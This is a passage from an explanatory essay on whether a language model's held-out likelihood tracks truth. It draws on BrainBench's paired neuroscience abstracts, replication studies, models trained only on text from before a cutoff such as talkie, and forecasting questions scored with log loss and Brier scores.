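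In another example, the scatter grew with x, but the model assumed it was constant. The question was whether x and y are related, meaning whether the slope of the line differs from zero. A correct Bayesian calculation under this model put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability, and the true slope was 1. Deshpande and colleagues then made the model less and less certain about the line. This improved the test log-likelihood, because the extra uncertainty made up for the scatter the model had left out. The version with the best score put the slope between −0.29 and 1.99, a range that includes zero, so an analyst who selected it would no longer have concluded that x and y are related.

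The test data contained values of y but not the slope, which nobody observes directly. The log score estimates how close the predictions are to the process that generates y, so a better score does not guarantee a better estimate of a parameter such as the slope. Deshpande and colleagues still consider the log score a compelling choice when the goal is to predict observations, but they ask researchers to state their goal and choose a measure that fits it.

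Topic models are an early example from text. They describe each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic is a list of words with probabilities. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) found that topic models with better held-out likelihood may produce less meaningful topics. In one of the paper's tests, described in Mayhew's lecture slides (2013), online workers saw a topic's five most probable words mixed with one word that was improbable in that topic, and tried to spot the intruder. For example, "tax" is easy to spot in "dog, cat, horse, cow, pig, tax".

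This test depends on human judgement. The intruder is fixed in advance, so the workers do not simply say which topics they like, but they can find it only if the other words go together in a way they recognise. A model that captured a real but unfamiliar pattern could therefore do badly. The result shows that better likelihood can make topics less recognisable to people, but it does not show that it makes them less true.

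### What measured data repair

Measurements largely remove the gap between what people say and what is true about the quantity measured. A planet's recorded position is its actual position, apart from measurement error. The best forecast of the record is therefore also a good forecast of the position, and the data contain no popular mistake for a model to imitate.

Measurements are less help in determining quantities that hardly affect them. A planet's path around its star does not reveal the planet's mass, however often it is recorded, but the path of a moon around the planet does. Held-out data that included moons would therefore distinguish two models that predict the planets' paths equally well but disagree about their masses. Random walks have a similar advantage over shortest paths, because they include streets and turns that an efficient driver would avoid.

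Such a test doesn't require anyone to approve of the model's answers, but someone has to know which extra observations would be informative. In the street-map studies, Vafa and colleagues used the true map to judge which routes were possible, and Beckmann and colleagues used it to find the intersections in the model's internal state. On an open scientific question, nobody knows the true answer, so the test has to use observations whose outcome depends on it.

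## Choosing between real and altered experimental results: BrainBench

A scientific abstract describes what researchers did and what they found, and the finding depends partly on how the world is. If a model that has never seen an abstract gives the reported finding a higher probability than its opposite, it has predicted something about the experiment. BrainBench scores models this way on test cases from neuroscience.

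### How BrainBench works

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) paired abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 with altered versions that changed the result but kept the background and methods. An altered version might replace "decreases" with "increases" or swap the roles of two brain regions. It had to stay consistent throughout, so that no later sentence revealed the original result. Neuroscientist coauthors wrote 200 of these cases, and GPT-4 wrote another 100.

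A model reads the two versions separately, and the one with the lower perplexity counts as its choice. This method uses no question or written answer.

Fifteen language models averaged 81.4% on the 200 cases written by neuroscientists, where guessing would give 50%. The 171 human experts saw both versions and tried to pick the original. They were right 63.4% of the time, or 66.2% counting only those who rated themselves most expert on a given case. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. With 200 cases, a score near 81% has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so the gap between models and experts is much too large to be due to chance.

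Chat versions of the models scored about 2 to 4 percentage points lower than their base models. Luo and colleagues suspect that tuning a model for conversation makes it worse at scientific inference.

### Memorisation, context and confidence

The models could have done well by remembering the published abstracts. To check, Luo and colleagues compared each model's perplexity with how well zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, compressed the text. A passage that zlib compresses badly but a model predicts easily has probably been memorised. They found this pattern in the Gettysburg Address but not in BrainBench. However, for the models whose training data was known, the measure barely separated articles in the training set from articles outside it, so the check can probably detect a speech copied thousands of times but not a paper that the model read once.

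Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the earlier papers were more likely to have had a preprint in the training data. A small model trained from scratch on neuroscience publications, with all BrainBench items excluded, also beat the experts.

The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed between the two versions. Any awkward wording from the edit would still be visible in those sentences, so it can't fully explain how the models spotted the altered version. They also did worse when the researchers replaced the surrounding sentences with ones from other abstracts in the same subfield. The models were therefore using information about the particular study, such as its methods.

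Luo and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the difference between the two perplexities. When they sorted the cases into 20 groups by this difference, accuracy rose with confidence for every model. They call the models calibrated, but this is a weaker property than calibration in the rain example, where a forecast of 70% should come true 70% of the time. The perplexity difference shows which choices are more likely to be right without giving the probability that any of them is.

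The likelihoods of the two versions imply a probability that each is the original. Suppose both versions of an abstract have 250 tokens, with perplexities of 8.0 and 8.1. The difference in total log loss is 250 × ln(8.1/8.0) = 3.1 nats, so the model assigns the first version about 22 times the probability of the second. If the two were equally likely beforehand to be the original, the implied probability that the first is the original is 96%. A developer could check whether the model is overconfident by applying the log score to these probabilities instead of counting only right and wrong choices.

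### Why the comparison removes most of the noise

Let m be the opening that both versions share, r the reported result and r′ the altered one, including everything that follows. By the chain rule,

log P(m, r) − log P(m, r′) = log P(r | m) − log P(r′ | m)

The loss on the shared opening cancels, so a model gains nothing from predicting punctuation or place names unusually well. The authors' vocabulary and writing habits affect both versions in nearly the same way. Contested claims are also no longer diluted by the surrounding words, as they were in web text, because each pair counts as one case, however few words differ.

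Perplexity brings back a small problem because it divides the loss by length, which can favour the less probable version. Suppose the original has 200 tokens and a total loss of 400 nats, and the altered version has 204 tokens and a total loss of 404 nats. The original is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable, but the altered version has the lower average loss, so it counts as the model's choice. Small edits limit the problem by keeping the lengths close. Comparing total losses avoids it, although totals favour shorter texts.

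The pairs also provide a better target than the share of writers who assert a claim, because the correct choice depends on what a laboratory reported after taking measurements. A model gets no credit for favoring an opinion popular among neuroscientists if the experiment contradicted it.

### Reading forwards, backwards and shuffled

The chain rule works in any order. A model can predict the methods and then the result, or the result and then the methods, and the probability of the whole abstract should be the same:

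P(methods) · P(result | methods) = P(result) · P(methods | result)

In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that perplexity is the same for every fixed order of the tokens, as long as the probabilities come from a single consistent distribution. To test whether trained networks behave this way, they trained 27 GPT-2 models of three sizes on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. The text ran forwards for some models, backwards for others, and in a fixed shuffled order for the rest.

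The forward and backward models had very similar perplexities on new text, with a correlation above 0.99. But the forward models' perplexities were consistently lower, and the gap grew from 0.19 standard deviations in the smallest models to 0.67 in the largest. The shuffled models' perplexities were more than two standard deviations higher. Luo, Xu and colleagues attribute these differences to the networks' attention, which favours certain positions, such as nearby tokens.

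A high perplexity can therefore mean that the order was hard for a network to learn, even when the content is the same. This matters most when a developer compares networks of different designs. In a BrainBench pair, one network reads both versions in the same order, so much of the distortion should cancel. The results give this limited support. Forward and backward models did not differ significantly on BrainBench, and both matched or beat the experts. The shuffled models could not be tested because the shuffle was defined for text that fills the model's context window, and many abstracts are shorter.

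The new experiment also corrected an earlier one by members of the same group, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), which had likewise found that backward models do well on BrainBench. The earlier models lacked a token marking the start of the text, and the backward models split words differently from the forward ones, so their perplexities were not comparable. In the earlier experiment, backward models agreed less than forward models with human experts about which cases were hard, but this difference disappeared in the corrected experiment.

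### Later tests in other sciences

*Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 100 recent abstracts on wastewater treatment. Thirty experts chose correctly about 77% of the time. Gemma 4, a small model from Google, scored about 81%. The 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 and a version trained further on wastewater research scored between 88% and 92%. The experts did much better than the neuroscientists did on BrainBench, so the alterations may have been easier to spot, and scores from the two fields are not directly comparable. In the benchmark's two other tasks, models write about a study's background and propose future research. Five large language models grade the answers, so those scores depend on the judges' preferences, unlike the perplexity score.

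Models do much worse when they have to state a prediction. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 multiple-choice, numerical and written-answer questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. The models' stated confidence was almost useless, because they were right about 20% of the time whether or not they called an outcome predictable. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable.

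In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used altered claims, as BrainBench does, but asked about each claim separately. One question was whether, by December 2025, a study would show that a certain type of drug strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the side effects. A study did show this, but GPT-5.4 answered no, and it answered yes to an altered version of the claim. None of the six models tested was right more than 52.6% of the time on such questions. GPT-5.4 scored 49.1% on them, but 79.2% on multiple-choice questions about which technical approach would succeed, where guessing would give 25%.

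Luo and colleagues argue that probabilities give more reliable judgements than prompting. Comparing BrainBench with the other tests can't show whether likelihood reveals knowledge that prompting misses, because the tests differ in other ways too. BrainBench provides the experiment that took place and only requires a choice between two results. The yes-or-no questions also depend on whether anyone ran the study in time, and SciPredict often requires an exact number or a full explanation. Settling the question would require scoring the same models on the same pairs with both methods.

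Comparing two versions directly removes one source of error. Wu and colleagues found that most models tend to answer yes or tend to answer no, whatever the claim. They corrected their scores for this bias, but a comparison of likelihoods needs no such correction because it doesn't involve yes-or-no answers.

### Results that do not replicate

The right answer in BrainBench is the published result, which may not be what another laboratory would find. Journals are more likely to publish striking effects than null results, and some published effects are due to chance in a small sample.

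SCORE, a seven-year programme involving 865 researchers, measured how often findings in social and behavioural research hold up (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). Only about half of the papers tested did so when new teams collected new data, as the science journalist Jones (2026) reports in *Score*. Small changes in method can lead to a different result, so a failed replication does not prove the original wrong. The rate in neuroscience may also be different.

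An invented example shows how this could affect a paired test. Suppose that 100 abstracts each report an effect, and 50 of the effects are real. One model correctly predicts the direction of every real effect and guesses at random in the other 50 pairs, so it picks the published result in 75 pairs on average. A second model always picks the result that researchers in the field expect. This matches the published result for 45 of the real effects and 40 of the false ones, because researchers are more inclined to believe and publish a chance result that fits their theory. The second model therefore scores higher, with 85, even though it is wrong about five real effects and confidently predicts 40 false ones.

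Someone could instead score models on how well they predict replications. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* invited teams to build systems that give each finding a probability of replicating. The organisers used the Brier score, a proper score that averages the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the finding replicated, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A system that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25, and one that picks probabilities at random between 0 and 1 scores 0.33 on average. In the first round, every team did better than random probabilities but worse than a constant 0.5.

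Later results from SCORE were only slightly more encouraging. Zimmer (2026) reports in the *New York Times* that the programme found AI predictions of replication to be better than random but far from perfect. Andrew Tyner, one of the researchers, said, "It's still not that impressive."

Other methods have shown some ability to predict which studies replicate. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, in *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science*, found in 299 replications that a paper's wording helps to predict whether it will replicate, even after they accounted for many features of the study and its authors. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had models play the participants in 14 studies and checked whether the original effect appeared. The best model had an F1 score of 77%, which combines the share of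 target cases a method finds with the share of its detections that are right. Nine of the 14 studies had replicated. If those nine are the target cases, a method that calls every study replicable scores 78%.

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, let people and simple trading programs bet on 30 replications whose outcomes were not yet public. The programs had learned from 402 earlier replications. Mixed markets generally did at least as well as markets of programs alone, except in marketing and education. These comparisons are rough because each field had only five studies.

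None of these three studies compares the likelihood of a published result with that of its reversal. In a simple experiment, a researcher could build BrainBench pairs from papers that other teams have since tried to replicate, and check whether the models prefer the published version more strongly when the finding held up. Each pair would need a third version that reports no effect, because a failed replication usually finds a weak effect or none, and rarely the opposite effect.

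### Surprising results and bad ones

Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured the perplexity of more than two million papers published after the models' training data ended. These are average perplexities of abstracts under Llama 3 8B:

| Papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary research articles | 9.15 |
| Papers that a panel of scientists called unsurprising | 9.14 |
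| Papers that the panel called surprising | 13.20 |
| Papers linked to *Nature*'s ten people of 2024 | 12.25 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.09 |

Celebrated papers and retracted papers both tend to have high perplexity. In the natural and social sciences, high-perplexity papers appeared more often in the most and least prestigious journals. A developer who used low perplexity as a sign of truth would reject breakthroughs along with bad research.

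Zhang and Evans compared different papers with each other, so differences in subject and style did not cancel out as they do in BrainBench. They replaced words with synonyms and found that perplexity stayed within half a standard deviation of its original value, which suggests that phrasing is only part of the explanation. Some of the relationships are also very weak. For example, the correlation between perplexity and reviewers' ratings of conference papers was as low as 0.03 for some models.

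Their result still suggests that a model is likely to fail on BrainBench when an experiment's result is surprising. If low perplexity reflects what a reader would expect from the existing literature, the model will tend to choose the expected result, whether or not it is the real one. That is reasonable for a forecaster if surprising results are rare. But an accuracy of 81% could come mostly from unsurprising experiments, and Luo and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for surprising ones.

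Adding more models would probably not help much. The same cases tended to be hard for different models, with an average correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.15 between models and human experts. Models trained on the same literature may share its mistakes. Human judgements overlap less with the models' choices, and Luo and colleagues report that combining the two gives better results than either alone.

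### Pairs for contested questions

A version of BrainBench for contested questions would start from experiments whose results the rival sides predict differently. If one side expects the growth rings in *Tyrannosaurus* bones to show fast growth and the other slow growth, the test could use two descriptions of the same study that differ only in the growth rate reported. Both sides would have to agree on the measurement and its meaning before anyone saw the result. Otherwise, the losing side could explain the result away, and the model would again be predicting how people argue.

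The studies should be ones that will be published whatever they find, such as preregistered replications. This removes much of the advantage of knowing which results journals like. The results must also be newer than the model's training data. This is hard to enforce, as attempts to build models from old text have shown.

The same person or program should write every version, including one that reports no effect, so that no version stands out in style. Other parts of the abstract can still reveal the result. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, three commercial models classified cancer trials with 79% to 88% accuracy from the trials' titles alone. A title that hints at the outcome would have to be changed to match each version's result, or left out.

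The test should also record what specialists expected before the results came in. If 80 of 100 experiments confirm the majority's expectation, a model that always sides with the majority scores 80%, almost the same as the average model on BrainBench. The other 20 experiments show whether a model has learned anything beyond the majority view, so the test needs enough of them to give a reliable score. Scoring the probability a model assigns to each version, not just its choice, would also reward it for giving the minority's prediction a probability of 0.4 when most specialists had dismissed it.

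Such a test would mostly be limited to models with public weights, since companies often don't reveal the probabilities their models assign to a text. It would also leave out disputes where nobody can name a measurement whose result the two sides would predict differently.

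## Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date

A time split gives a model questions whose answers it cannot have read. The developer trains the model on text written before a cutoff date and scores it on later text. Most commercial models have cutoffs within the last year or two, and few scientific disputes end that quickly. A 1930 cutoff leaves more than ninety years for disputes to end. In 1930, for example, geologists disagreed about whether the continents had moved, and today they agree that South America and Africa were once joined.

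To keep later text held out, researchers train models from scratch on old text alone. A modern model told to write as if it were 1910 has still been trained on later text, and *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) argues that neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes the anachronisms. Owain Evans calls models trained only on old text vintage models, and in his talk *Vintage Large Language Models* he proposes using them to test methods of forecasting and scientific invention. Their training text contains no chatbot prose, though publishers and librarians still decided what to print and keep.

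### Surprise at events after the cutoff

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The paper compares it with a modern twin, which has the same design and was trained on FineWeb with the same amount of computation. The twin does better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The two models perform similarly on core language understanding and numeracy.

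Levine and colleagues then computed talkie's log loss in bits per byte, which they call surprisingness, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Average surprisingness rises for events after the cutoff, most sharply in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. They present this as an early attempt to study how well a model predicts the future.

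*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind BrainBench) reports a similar test of TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. The researchers collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025 and checked in two ways whether the model kept to its cutoff. They measured its log loss on each event's description and year, and they tested its recall by describing an event and asking what it was and when it happened. A modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked the answers. The strict standard required the right year and a correct detail that the question had not supplied, while the relaxed standard required only the detail.

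The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned versions of three vintage models.

| Model and cutoff | Bits per byte, events before / after cutoff | Strict recall, before / after | Relaxed recall, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, 1913 | 1.227 / 1.616 | 6.2% / 0.1% | 20.3% / 0.6% |
| talkie, 1930 | 1.320 / 1.870 | 34.5% / 0.0% | 53.3% / 0.9% |
| GPT-1900, 1900 | 1.541 / 2.186 | 5.6% / 0.0% | 13.5% / 0.2% |

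Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model whose training data probably covered nearly all the events, showed no such rise across the centuries. Only 38 events fell after its own cutoff, and its loss was higher on those too, at 1.214 bits per byte compared with 0.855 on the rest.

The losses are good evidence that the cutoffs are roughly where the developers wanted them, but the recall figures are weaker evidence that no later text leaked in. TypewriterLM could date and describe only 6.2% of the events before 1913, which its corpus could have covered, so it would probably fail to recall most later events even if text about them had leaked.

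Neither test measures how wrong a model's beliefs are. The base version of talkie had a loss of 1.138 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.605 on later ones, a difference of 47 bits for a 100-byte description. Suppose the content of such a description depended on one yes-or-no dispute. A model that raised the probability it gave the true side from 10% to 90% would save log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, about 7% of the difference. Few descriptions of historical events depend on a factual dispute, so the rest of the difference must have other causes.

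### Four causes of higher loss on later text

Later text can be harder to predict because the language has changed, people write about new topics, unforeseeable events occurred, or the model learned something false. Total log loss combines all four effects, though only the last concerns whether the model's beliefs are true.

Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, to separate the effects of language and topic. They first removed the questions that required knowledge from after 1800, which barely changed TypewriterLM's accuracy (36.1% before, 36.2% after). They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of the remaining questions in older prose, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.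 Style mattered much more than topic on these scenes. But today's Wikipedia editors wrote all the event descriptions, whatever the century of the event, so changing style cannot explain much of the rise in loss after 1913.

Style can even determine which answer a model assigns the highest likelihood. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. For models with public weights, they compared the average log-likelihood per token of an authentic period answer with that of three to seven wrong or anachronistic alternatives.

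| Model | Missing sentences and phrases | Passages for a given context | Knowledge and inference | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (base) | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% | 0.1574 |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% | 0.1627 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% | 0.1628 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% | 0.1601 |

The percentages show how often the authentic answer had the highest likelihood. Guessing would succeed at least one time in eight, so Qwen 2.5 7B did worse than chance on missing text and on passages. Underwood and colleagues explain that these answers are long enough for style to determine their likelihood, and that a modern model may assign a higher likelihood to a modern imitation than to the authentic answer. Fine-tuning on period text quadrupled Qwen's score on missing text but slightly lowered its score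 on knowledge and inference, which suggests that it improved the model's grasp of period style but not its knowledge.

Even a perfect score on Chronologic would not show that a model's beliefs were true, because many of the correct answers are what someone of the period wrote. One question asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu might have answered in 1922. The correct answer credits Indians themselves. One of the wrong answers, taken from a colonial government report of 1882, credits Macaulay. It would have been the correct one if the question had asked for the colonial government's view.

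The clearest evidence about topics comes from classical Chinese. For *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a 983-million-parameter model on 12,262 books identified as composed before 1840. Liu tested it on the annals of the Qing dynasty, compiled by historians between 1914 and 1927, which cover events before and after the cutoff. Some passages are harder than others for any model, so Liu divided each model's loss by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same passages. The table shows the ratio of this relative loss for events after 1840 to that for events up to 1820, so a value of 1 means the relative loss did not rise.

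| Model | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | 1.38 |
| Smaller model, same corpus | 1.33 |
| Smaller model, same corpus plus later material, mostly court records | 1.16 |
| Smaller model, without books from the Qing dynasty (1644 onwards) | 1.09 |
| GPT-2 model whose corpus includes the annals themselves | 1.09 |
| Four modern general-purpose models | 0.99–1.01 |

Relative loss therefore also rises for models whose training text does not end in 1840, even for one that trained on the annals. In the controlled comparison, which is more informative, the later material added only 2.7% to the corpus but removed about half of the rise. The models with and without it had nearly equal losses for every decade up to the 1810s and diverged in the 1820s, when the added court records begin. Liu concludes that the ratio measures how much of each year's record a model has trained on. A model with low loss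 on the events of 1850 has probably trained on a source about them, which is different from having predicted them or having represented the world accurately as of 1840.

The annals also show an effect of style. Liu's first version of the corpus effectively ended in 1644, and the model trained on it was tested on two accounts of the years 1616 to 1643. Its loss relative to Qwen was 1.04 on a history of the Ming dynasty and 1.27 on the Qing annals. Both accounts cover the same years, so the difference must come from their prose or their sources.

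Unforeseeable events would raise the loss even for a model with no false beliefs. Someone who had made the best possible use of everything printed by 1930 would still have given a tiny probability to the name of the winner of the 1960 American presidential election. A false belief raises the loss only where the text depends on it. A model that treats the continents as fixed will do badly on parts of a geology textbook from 1975, but unfamiliar terms and reports of new measurements on the same pages will also raise its loss.

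### A test on disputes settled after the cutoff

A researcher could isolate the false belief by writing two statements in the language of the period that differ only in which side they take. A pair for talkie might be "The coasts of Brazil and West Africa were formerly united" and "The coasts of Brazil and West Africa were never united". As with the paired abstracts in BrainBench, the shared words cancel when the two are compared. Both statements concern a topic that people discussed before 1931, and neither reports a later event.

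Let s⁺ be the statement that later proved true, s⁻ its opposite and m a neutral opening that comes before both. The log-likelihood ratio is

L = log P(s⁺ | m) − log P(s⁻ | m)

This has to be compared with the balance of opinion in the training text. Suppose that readers go through a sample of passages on the subject and find that a share b of them favour s⁺. A model that copied opinion would have L = log [b/(1 − b)], so the quantity of interest is the excess

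E = L − log [b/(1 − b)]

If 20% of the passages favour drift, a model that copies that proportion has L = −1.39 nats. A model that gives the true statement 40% of the pair's combined probability has L = −0.41 and E = 0.98. It still gives the majority's false statement the higher probability, but less than the 80% that copying would give. A model that gives the true statement only 10% has E = −0.81, because it gives the false statement more probability than copying would.

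A positive excess is possible in principle because the text may contain evidence for a minority view even if most writers dismiss it. According to Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents*, the cartographer Abraham Ortelius noticed in 1596 that the coastlines of Africa and South America match. A model that lowered its loss by connecting such observations with reports of fossils and rocks might give continental drift a higher probability than its supporters' share of the text.

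A single pair is weak evidence, because "formerly united" may be a more common phrase than "never united". The researcher should average over several wordings, with the negation on the true side in half of them, and then over many disputes. Suppose the excess has a true average of 0.3 nats and a standard deviation of 1 nat across disputes. With 20 disputes, the standard error is 0.22 nats, which is too large to distinguish 0.3 from zero. It takes about 45 disputes for the average to be two standard errors above zero.

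To learn whether held-out likelihood selects for truth, the researcher also needs to compare several models. They could train models of different sizes on the same old corpus, measure each one's loss on reserved text from the same period, and check whether the models with lower loss have a larger excess. If the excess stays near zero as the loss falls, the models with lower loss are only better at imitating what people wrote.

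The balance of opinion is hard to measure because it depends on which texts are counted. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), summarising an essay by the historian Benjamin Breen, notes that 1930 is talkie's cutoff and that the model did not train only on texts from that year. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, and most earlier writers assumed without argument that the continents were fixed. Suppose that 200 passages favour drift, 800 reject it and 4,000 older ones assume that the continents never moved. Leaving out the older passages makes b equal to 0.2, and counting them makes it 0.04. A model with L = −2 then has an excess of −0.61 on the first count and +1.18 on the second, so the sign of the excess depends on whether the older passages are included. Putting a date such as 1928 in the neutral opening would help, provided that the model distinguishes the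 1920s from the 1870s. The researcher could also count specialists separately, because a model that imitates experts will have a positive excess whenever experts were more often right than other writers.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports the nearest experiment, which trained a 110-million-parameter model on a general corpus, fine-tuned it on astronomy that placed the Earth at the centre of the universe, and counted how often its generated text expressed each view. Statements about a moving Earth became rarer after the fine-tuning, but so did geocentric statements, which fell from 3.3% to 1.9% of outputs. The paper does not conclude that such a model could reason its way to a Sun-centred system. Small models seldom state a clear position when they write freely, which is a reason to compare the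 likelihoods of paired statements instead. A likelihood ratio can be calculated for every pair, even if the model would never have written either statement.

### Leaked text

All three corpora contain material from after their cutoffs. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's corpus for anachronisms, but an earlier 7-billion-parameter version could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president. The 13-billion-parameter version has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later material can get in through modern introductions and footnotes in old books, or through wrong dates in library catalogues.

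Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to publications that appear over many years. Their filter used the catalogue's main date, which for a journal or series may be the year it began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* started in 1882, so a later volume that mentions the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 passed as a nineteenth-century text. A passage about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 got through in the same way, in a congressional journal that started in 1789.

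Liu had no publication dates, so the first version of the corpus assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty, because his surname and the dynasty's name are written with the same character. After rebuilding the corpus, Liu searched it for signs of modernity that the cleaning rules had not used, and found at least four books that probably date from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor of 1924. None of the tests on the finished model detected this material.

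Traces of leaked modern text hardly affect an average loss, but they could ruin the test on settled disputes. Adding 100 leaked passages in favour of continental drift to the 200 for it and 800 against would raise the share in favour from 20% to 27%. If each leaked passage has 200 tokens, the 100 passages make up less than a ten-millionth of talkie's corpus. Leaked text is also biased, because later writers nearly all take the side that won. A researcher who counts opinions in the corpus has a good chance of finding these passages, and can also search for terms such as "plate tectonics" that came into use as the dispute was settled.

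Tools that process old text can also leak modern information into it. Levine and colleagues found that modern image-reading models insert modern facts when transcribing old pages. The researchers also tuned talkie's chat version on replies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rated, which introduces both modern knowledge and a modern model's approval. The test should therefore use the base model.

Whoever writes the paired statements knows how the dispute ended, and this may affect the wording. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a similar problem in an astronomy pilot, in which several systems proposed research questions and the researchers looked for answers in papers from 2021 to 2026. A language model prompted directly wrote the questions most similar to the later literature (0.732, compared with 0.593 to 0.668 for the other systems), but the later papers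 fully answered none of them. The model had apparently picked up the later phrasing from its training data. Taking the statements from period books, with as few changes as possible, would avoid most of this problem.

### Small corpora

If the average excess were zero, the cause might be the model's weakness and not the training objective. All text from before 1931 has to be digitized, and conventional software makes many mistakes when it transcribes scanned pages. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on such transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, but that is still far less than FineWeb contains, and the supply of text from before 1931 is fixed.

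A researcher can check whether a model is too weak by including disputes that ended before the cutoff. If the model doesn't assign higher probability to the right side even when its corpus records the outcome, it is unlikely to infer the right side of unsettled disputes from scattered evidence. The cutoff also has to suit the dispute. TypewriterLM's text ends in 1913, only a year after Wegener proposed continental drift, so its English sources can hardly have discussed the idea. The model would be better suited to the question of whether spiral nebulae were separate galaxies, which astronomers settled in the 1920s.

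### Choosing the disputes

People remember the disputes in which a lone scientist turned out to be right. A model could get a perfect score on a list of only such cases by always favouring the minority, or on a list of only the opposite cases by always favouring the majority. The excess only partly corrects for this. A model that pulls every probability towards one half has a positive excess whenever the minority was right and a negative one whenever the majority was, regardless of the evidence.

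The researcher should therefore draw the disputes from lists made at the time, such as the open problems in a 1929 textbook, and include every one that has since been settled. In the astronomy pilot, one baseline system generated questions by inserting highly cited papers into a fixed template about whether a paper's conclusion holds. The judge marked 30% of its questions as answered, more than for any other system. The researchers attribute this partly to hindsight in the choice of papers and partly to the fact that other astronomers re-examine famous results anyway.

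Someone who knows the outcome also has to decide what was settled. According to Works in Progress, the idea that continents move went from the fringe to general acceptance in about ten years, around 1969. But Wegener's own theory was wrong in many respects, according to an article in Scientific American, because whole plates of the crust move, not single continents, and the force that drives them comes from inside the Earth. "Wegener's theory is correct" would therefore be a poor test statement, because a model could reject it for good reasons. "The coasts of Brazil and West Africa were formerly united" is narrow enough to have a clear answer, and it would have meant the same to a geologist in 1930 as it does to one today.

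## Forecasting systems scored on questions that events have settled

The dispute over the continents took decades to end, but an election, a court ruling or a monthly inflation figure settles a question within weeks. A forecasting system gives probabilities for such events in advance and is scored on what happened, not on what people wrote. Each question is a small time split, because the model may use only information published by a set date.

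### From a dated question to a score

The dataset in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of whether the Trump administration would officially announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model reads news articles published up to 15 January, reasons about them and gives a probability. A separate resolver, which never sees the forecast, then uses later articles to record whether the announcement came. If the forecast is 20% and no announcement comes, the log loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 nats and the Brier score, the squared error, is 0.2² = 0.04.

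The sum of the log scores over many questions is the held-out log-likelihood of the outcomes. Nobody rates the answers, and agreeing with most writers improves the score only when they are right about the event. The events were already over when the model forecast them, so its predictions could not influence them.

The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong:

| Probability given to an event that did not happen | Log loss in nats | Brier score |
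|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.980 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.998 |

If an event does not happen, raising its forecast probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 nats to the log loss but only 0.018 to the Brier score. At 100%, the log loss is infinite, whereas the Brier score cannot exceed 1. Developers who train with the log score therefore often limit forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

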